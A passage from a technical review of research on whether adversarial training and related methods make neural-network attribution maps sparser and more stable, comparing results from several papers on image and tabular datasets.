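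Chen and colleagues chose 50 points because that setting gave the most stable attributions, and they reported that run in their main results. They ran similar searches for IG-SUM-NORM and the other datasets. Picking the best of several runs overstates a method's performance when the runs vary this much. The top-100 intersection ranges over almost 12 points in this test, while IG-NORM's lead over adversarial training on MNIST is about 9. If the variation comes from chance differences between training runs, a single run per method cannot establish a lead of that size. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) later reported that IG-NORM is sensitive to the initial weights, which is consistent with this explanation. The gap between natural training and all the other methods on Flower is much too large for such variation to explain.

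### Sparseness in 2020

Chalasani and colleagues asked whether adversarial training makes attributions sparser than natural training does, and whether it works better for this than ℓ1 regularisation, the weight penalty used in the Lasso. They hypothesised that, for each dataset, some perturbation budget would make attributions much sparser with little loss of accuracy.

Their measure was the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. It sorts the absolute scores of the d features from smallest to largest, v₍₁₎ to v₍d₎, and calculates

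G = 1 − 2 × Σ (v₍ₖ₎ / ‖v‖₁) × (d − k + 0.5) / d

For example, four features could have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 1. The factors (d − k + 0.5)/d are then 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. Multiplying each score by its factor and adding the results gives 0.0875 + 0.0625 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.3, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Four equal scores would give 0. If one feature had the whole score, G would be 0.75, and this maximum approaches 1 as the number of features grows. For comparison with the results below, moving 0.04 from the smallest score in this example to the largest raises G from 0.4 to 0.46.

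They used convolutional networks for the image datasets, including a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, and logistic regression for the tabular ones. The Mushroom data describe 8,142 mushrooms, which the model has to classify as edible or not, and Spambase has 57 numerical features for each of 4,601 emails. The attributions here explain the predicted probability of the true class, not the loss. Some inputs are sparse to start with, like MNIST images with their black background, so even a naturally trained network can score well on them. Chalasani and colleagues therefore reported each method's gain over natural training, averaged over the test examples:

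| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Gini gain, ℓ1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.15 |

On images, adversarial training produced clearly sparser attributions than ℓ1 regularisation. It reduced accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on MNIST and 4.7 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.4 and 3.4 for ℓ1 regularisation. The 4.7-point loss is hard to reconcile with the abstract's phrase "little degradation in performance". Because ℓ1 regularisation lost less accuracy, a stronger penalty might have narrowed the difference in sparseness. Chalasani and colleagues checked this by varying the strength of both methods and plotting sparseness against accuracy. Adversarial training still gave sparser attributions at comparable accuracy.

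On tabular data, adversarial training and ℓ1 regularisation differed little. They tied on Mushroom, and adversarial training's small lead on Spambase came with a larger loss of accuracy. An earlier version of the paper reported slightly different figures (0.07 against 0.06 on Mushroom and 0.12 against 0.10 on Spambase), but the gaps were also small. Chalasani and colleagues explain the near-tie by their formula for IG in one-layer networks, where sparse weights lead directly to sparse attributions, so any technique that shrinks weights is enough. They add that adversarial training also makes networks more robust to attacks, which ℓ1 regularisation was not designed to do.

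The theory only partly matches the experiments. In logistic regression, where the theorem explains the sparseness, a simpler and older method does about as well as adversarial training. Adversarial training has a real advantage in deep networks, but the theorem does not cover these, and Chalasani and colleagues acknowledge that sparse attributions there need not come from sparse weights. This also makes ℓ1 regularisation a rather weak baseline in deep networks, since it acts on the weights, which are not closely linked to the attributions. A penalty on the input gradients would have been a harder test.

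They also considered the objection that one could instead remove weak features before training. They replied that adversarial training needs only a search over budgets, while removing features means rebuilding the data each time, and that it is unclear how to remove a single value of a categorical feature. They gave no measurements comparing the two approaches.

The CIFAR-10 result depends on an unusually small budget of 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, whereas Chen and colleagues had used 8 for their colour images. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which allowed any budget that worked, but it means the network was trained against only a very weak attacker. The gain in sparseness on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot be combined with stability results from networks trained at a budget of 8 as if both came from one network.

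Chalasani and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeepSHAP, which approximates the Shapley approach of averaging over feature orderings. The maps from adversarially trained networks were again sparser on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the effect was visually even more striking than with IG. They had difficulty running DeepSHAP on CIFAR-10 and have no DeepSHAP results for that dataset. Because the two methods agree, the sparseness is less likely to be a quirk of IG.

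In their 2020 experiments, Chalasani and colleagues measured only the sparseness of attributions. They did not attack the attributions, so only the equivalence theorem supports their claim about stability. For deep networks, the evidence that adversarial training stabilises attributions comes from the 2019 experiments, which did not measure sparseness.

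## What later tests by other researchers found

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured both the sparseness and the stability of attributions on the same deep networks, which neither of Jha's papers had done. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and followed Chalasani and colleagues in choosing networks for the first two. They trained each network in three ways: naturally, adversarially, and adversarially with an added smoothing step. They compared the saliency maps on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly.

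The table gives their results for IG. A lower relative output stability means a more stable map.

| Dataset and measure | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Gini index | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST, relative output stability | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Gini index | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, relative output stability | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
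| ImageNette, Gini index | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ImageNette, relative output stability | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

The sparseness result from 2020 holds up. The gain is 0.06 on Fashion-MNIST, the same as before, and 0.10 on CIFAR-10, slightly larger than the earlier 0.081. On ImageNette it is only 0.03. Stability, however, got worse on all three datasets by this measure.

### What relative output stability measures

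Relative output stability compares how much the attribution changes with how much the output changes:

max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, ε_min)

φ is the attribution and z is the vector of logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. The division by φ(x) is done feature by feature, and ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

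Adversarial training can worsen this ratio by making the output change less, as it is designed to do. Suppose a perturbation changes a natural network's attribution by 10 and its logits by 2, for a ratio of 5. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 6 and 1, the ratio rises to 6 even though the attribution map has become more stable. Sparseness can also raise the ratio, because a sparse map has many pixels with scores near zero, and a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1.

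The deterioration is 27% on Fashion-MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and under 1% on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues don't report the two parts of the ratio separately, so their results don't show how much of the deterioration is real.

Their other stability test favoured adversarial training. They added random noise to each image and used structural similarity, which measures how similar two images are in brightness, contrast and local pattern, to compare the maps before and after. This measure has the opposite bias. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, found that it gave high scores to one method's sparse maps even when the highlighted regions differed. Random noise is also a much weaker test than the deliberate attacks of 2019, so the retest supports the claim about sparseness much more strongly than the claim about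 stability.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual measures of attribution robustness largely ignore changes in the output. An attack may lower a network's confidence in "windflower" from 99% to 51% without changing the label. The explanation ought to change then, and completeness forces the IG scores to add up to a different total. Kiourti and colleagues would compare only nearby inputs with nearly the same logit for the predicted class. Limiting the output change this way also avoids dividing by a very small number.

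They want to rate attribution methods, so a fragile network distorts their measurements. Chen and colleagues set out to change the network itself, so stabilizing its output is a legitimate way for them to stabilize the attribution map. The objection still affects how to interpret the top-k results from 2019. Adversarial training may have raised the intersection partly by making the output more stable, and those experiments don't separate this effect from more stable explanations of the same output.

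### A bound on the change in IG

Bhusal and colleagues also bound the difference between two explanations that share a baseline, which the penalty in Jha's papers does not cap. For a one-layer network H(w·x) with baseline u, they prove:

‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖ ≤ (sup|H′| ‖w‖ + ½ sup|H″| ‖w‖² ‖x − u‖) × ‖x′ − x‖

All the norms are Euclidean, and sup means the largest possible value. The bound grows with the distance between the input and the baseline. For the earlier logistic-loss example with weights (2, −1), the bound is 0.44 at the input (1, 1), where the actual change is 0.08, and 2.21 at (10, 19), where the actual change is 0.91. Smaller weights lower the bound, so adversarial training can stabilise IG in one-layer networks by shrinking the weights. The proof does not extend to deeper networks.

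### Smoothing the feature maps

To recover some stability, Bhusal and colleagues insert a smoothing block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each channel of the intermediate image with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with learned weights and adds the result to the unblurred version. This is meant to suppress fine-grained fluctuations that would otherwise make the gradient vary sharply.

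The block kept nearly all the sparseness but reversed only about a third of the deterioration on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the paper gives two values for the same smoothed network, 4.36 and 4.16, and only the lower is better than natural training's. The choice of filter also matters. On ImageNette, averaging and median filters lowered the score to 5.03 and 5.08, well below natural training's, but on Fashion-MNIST they made the score worse than adversarial training alone did.

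### Accuracy and the training budget

Adversarial training lowered natural accuracy from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. These losses are much larger than the 4.7 points that Chalasani and colleagues reported for Fashion-MNIST.

The budget probably explains much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues used 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 25 on the scale where Chalasani and colleagues had used 1. For their 2020 experiments, Chalasani and colleagues had looked for a budget that reduced accuracy only slightly, while Bhusal and colleagues used a fixed one.

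The size of the budget doesn't explain the other losses. Chen and colleagues also used a budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, with a similar two-layer convolutional network, and lost only about 5 points. On ImageNette the budget was 1/255, yet the loss was the largest of the three. The adversarially trained ImageNette network classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly, so the training may have gone badly.

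Gong and colleagues got a much better result on ImageNette with a different network and a one-step attack. Their maps are plain gradients:

| Training budget | Gini index | Accuracy | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural training) | 0.465 | 89.04% | 1.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.567 | 90.46% | 2.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.620 | 84.13% | 2.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.655 | 78.85% | 1.97 |

With the smallest budget, the maps became clearly sparser and accuracy did not fall. This is good evidence for the 2020 hypothesis that some budget gives much sparser attributions with little loss of accuracy. Larger budgets made the maps even sparser but greatly reduced accuracy.

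Gong and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on the input gradient directly to natural training. For small perturbation budgets, this is nearly the same objective as adversarial training, but the resulting attribution maps still looked unstructured. They think this is because such a penalty is hard to optimise, which is consistent with the trouble Chen and colleagues had with theirs.

### Faithfulness and human ratings

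The last column of the table shows DiffROAR, a test of faithfulness. It removes either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored pixels from the images and compares the predictive power of the two reduced datasets. A higher score means that the map ranks the useful pixels better. Adversarial training improved the score most at the smallest budget. The maps were sparsest at a budget of 0.10, but their score was almost as low as with natural training.

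Gong and colleagues also built a test on synthetic images in which they knew which pixels distinguished the classes. With adversarial training, the maps found 65% of those pixels, up from 44%, and the share of highlighted pixels that were correct rose from 16% to 31%. When the researchers also scored the maps on finding the region that only shows where the object is, both shares fell; the sparser maps had left out much of that region.

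Bhusal and colleagues used a test called ROAD, which replaces the highest-scored pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels and measures how far the network's performance drops. A larger drop suggests that the map found pixels the network relies on. For IG, adversarial training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, and lowered it from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. But these scores compare different networks, and a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels would score higher even if its map were no better.

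They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 on a scale from 1 to 5. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They didn't know which network had produced each map.

| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
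|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the maps from adversarially trained networks, although some called them "sharper but incomplete". The study used only plain gradient maps, and the preference might be weaker for IG maps, which are sparser. The questions measured how convincing a map seemed. Nobody tested whether the maps helped the students predict the network's behaviour or notice its mistakes, which matters because a map does harm if it raises trust in a wrong classification.

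### The 2019 objectives as a baseline

Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) improved on the 2019 results in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*. They argued that IG-SUM-NORM wrongly gives equal weight to score changes in important and unimportant pixels. Their objective penalises score changes in important pixels more heavily. It also concentrates the attribution for the correct class on a few pixels and spreads out the attribution for the most likely wrong class.

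Under the same kind of attack, this raised top-k intersection over IG-SUM-NORM from 72.45% to 81.00% on MNIST and from 72.08% to 81.50% on Fashion-MNIST. On GTSRB and Flower, the gains were about 3 points. Natural accuracy was no lower on any of the four datasets, and training took at most 20–25% longer. The baseline figures are identical to those Chen and colleagues published, so the comparison does not independently replicate the 2019 results.

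In one of their side experiments, they used only the term that concentrates the correct class's attribution and spreads out the wrong class's. Top-k intersection was still higher than IG-SUM-NORM's on all three datasets they tried, reaching 78.77% on Fashion-MNIST. Sparser attributions may therefore be easier to keep stable, though this training also used attacks on the attribution.

Sarkar and colleagues also asked ten people which map was truest to the object in the image. For Flower, seven chose the new method's map, three chose IG-SUM-NORM's and none chose adversarial training's. For MNIST, the counts were four, three and three, in the same order. The Flower result favours the attribution penalties over plain adversarial training, but it is weak evidence because only ten people took part.

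Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, used IG-NORM as a baseline on CIFAR-10, a dataset Chen and colleagues had not tested it on. They limited the total Euclidean size of the attack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and IGR is a later method by Wang and Kong that trains the attribution to keep its direction.

| Training | Top-k intersection for IG | Kendall's correlation |
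|---|---|---|
| Natural | 47.4% | 0.174 |
| TRADES | 68.2% | 0.503 |
| IG-NORM | 70.8% | 0.510 |
| IGR | 84.0% | 0.784 |

As in 2019, IG-NORM is far better than natural training but only slightly better than a method that protects predictions alone. IGR's large lead shows that the 2019 attribution penalty left much room for improvement.

Wang and Kong's main result is a guarantee that holds for every attack within the budget, while the experiments above cover only the attacks that the researchers tried. The guarantee applies to a smoothed attribution, which is the average attribution over random points in a ball around the input. If the attacker moves the input slightly, the old and new balls still overlap, which limits how much the average can change direction. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.5 and a ball of radius 3.5, they guarantee a cosine similarity between the smoothed attributions before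 and after an attack of at least 0.51 for natural training, 0.59 for IG-NORM and 0.64 for IGR. These guarantees are loose, since a cosine of 0.59 still allows the attribution to turn by about 54 degrees, but they rank the training methods in the same order as the attacks did.

### Computing cost and newer networks

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour found that an explicit penalty on the input gradient made training about four times slower. Their penalty uses the gradient at a single point, so the 2019 objectives, which need gradients at many points, should slow training considerably more.

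Other researchers propose an alternative that adds no computation: training with a learning rate just below the level at which training breaks down. Large steps overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so the weights can settle only where the loss is fairly flat. Under idealised assumptions, they prove that this flatness with respect to the weights carries over to the inputs and reduces the curvature that makes gradients easy to attack.

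The table gives their results for a ResNet50 on ImageNette. Sensitivity is the largest change their attack could cause in the attribution's direction, from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal).

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity, gradient | Sensitivity, IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, learning rate 0.005 | 77% | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Natural, learning rate 0.5 | 83% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
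| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 0.04 |

For plain gradients, a larger learning rate did as well as the penalty and better than adversarial training. For IG, adversarial training was at least as good. On CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, adversarial training reduced the sensitivity of IG from 0.11 to 0.07, while the larger learning rate increased it to 0.14. The comparison also puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, because its perturbation budget on ImageNette was only 0.0001, a small fraction of one brightness level. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose settings that favoured accuracy, and a larger budget might have given steadier maps but lower accuracy.

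The larger learning rate also made gradient maps steadier in a vision transformer, a newer type of network that splits an image into patches. But people often explain transformers by their attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. The larger learning rate raised the sensitivity of one common attention map, attention rollout, from 0.12 to 0.35. Adversarial training lowered it only from 0.12 to 0.10.

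Mehrpanah and colleagues explain this by how evenly the attention is spread. An attacker can't move attention far if it has to stay nearly uniform, but can shift concentrated attention from one patch to another. Large learning rates make attention more concentrated. More concise softmax attention maps are therefore less robust, the opposite of what Jha and his co-authors found for gradient-based attributions. When the attention weights no longer had to add up to 1, the larger learning rate reduced the sensitivity of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17, but removing this requirement means training the transformer from scratch.

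### Stability across training runs

An attribution map can stay nearly the same under every small change to the image and still depend on incidental details of training. If a hospital retrained its network on nearly the same data, doctors would expect similar explanations.

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, encountered this problem with photographs of skin lesions. They trained networks on 2,400 images to tell melanoma from two benign conditions. Judging by eye, they found that adversarial training made gradient and IG maps sharper and concentrated them on the lesion, especially on variation in colour, a common sign of melanoma. Some maps were still noisy or highlighted hairs and dark regions. The maps also depended heavily on the training budget. They attributed this partly to the instability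 of saliency methods under "training noise", presumably chance differences between runs.

Gong and colleagues measured how much attribution maps differ between networks trained on ImageNette. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, after swapping 10% of the training data for test data, and compared the two networks' maps for the same images. Adversarial training made the maps considerably more alike than natural training did, both in structural similarity and in the overlap of the highest-scored pixels. The overlap matters more because structural similarity can favour sparse maps.

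The two studies are compatible, because adversarial training can reduce the variation between runs and still leave enough to change what a doctor sees in a particular map. Gong and colleagues used everyday photographs and plain gradients, so it is still unknown how much variation remains in IG maps of medical images.
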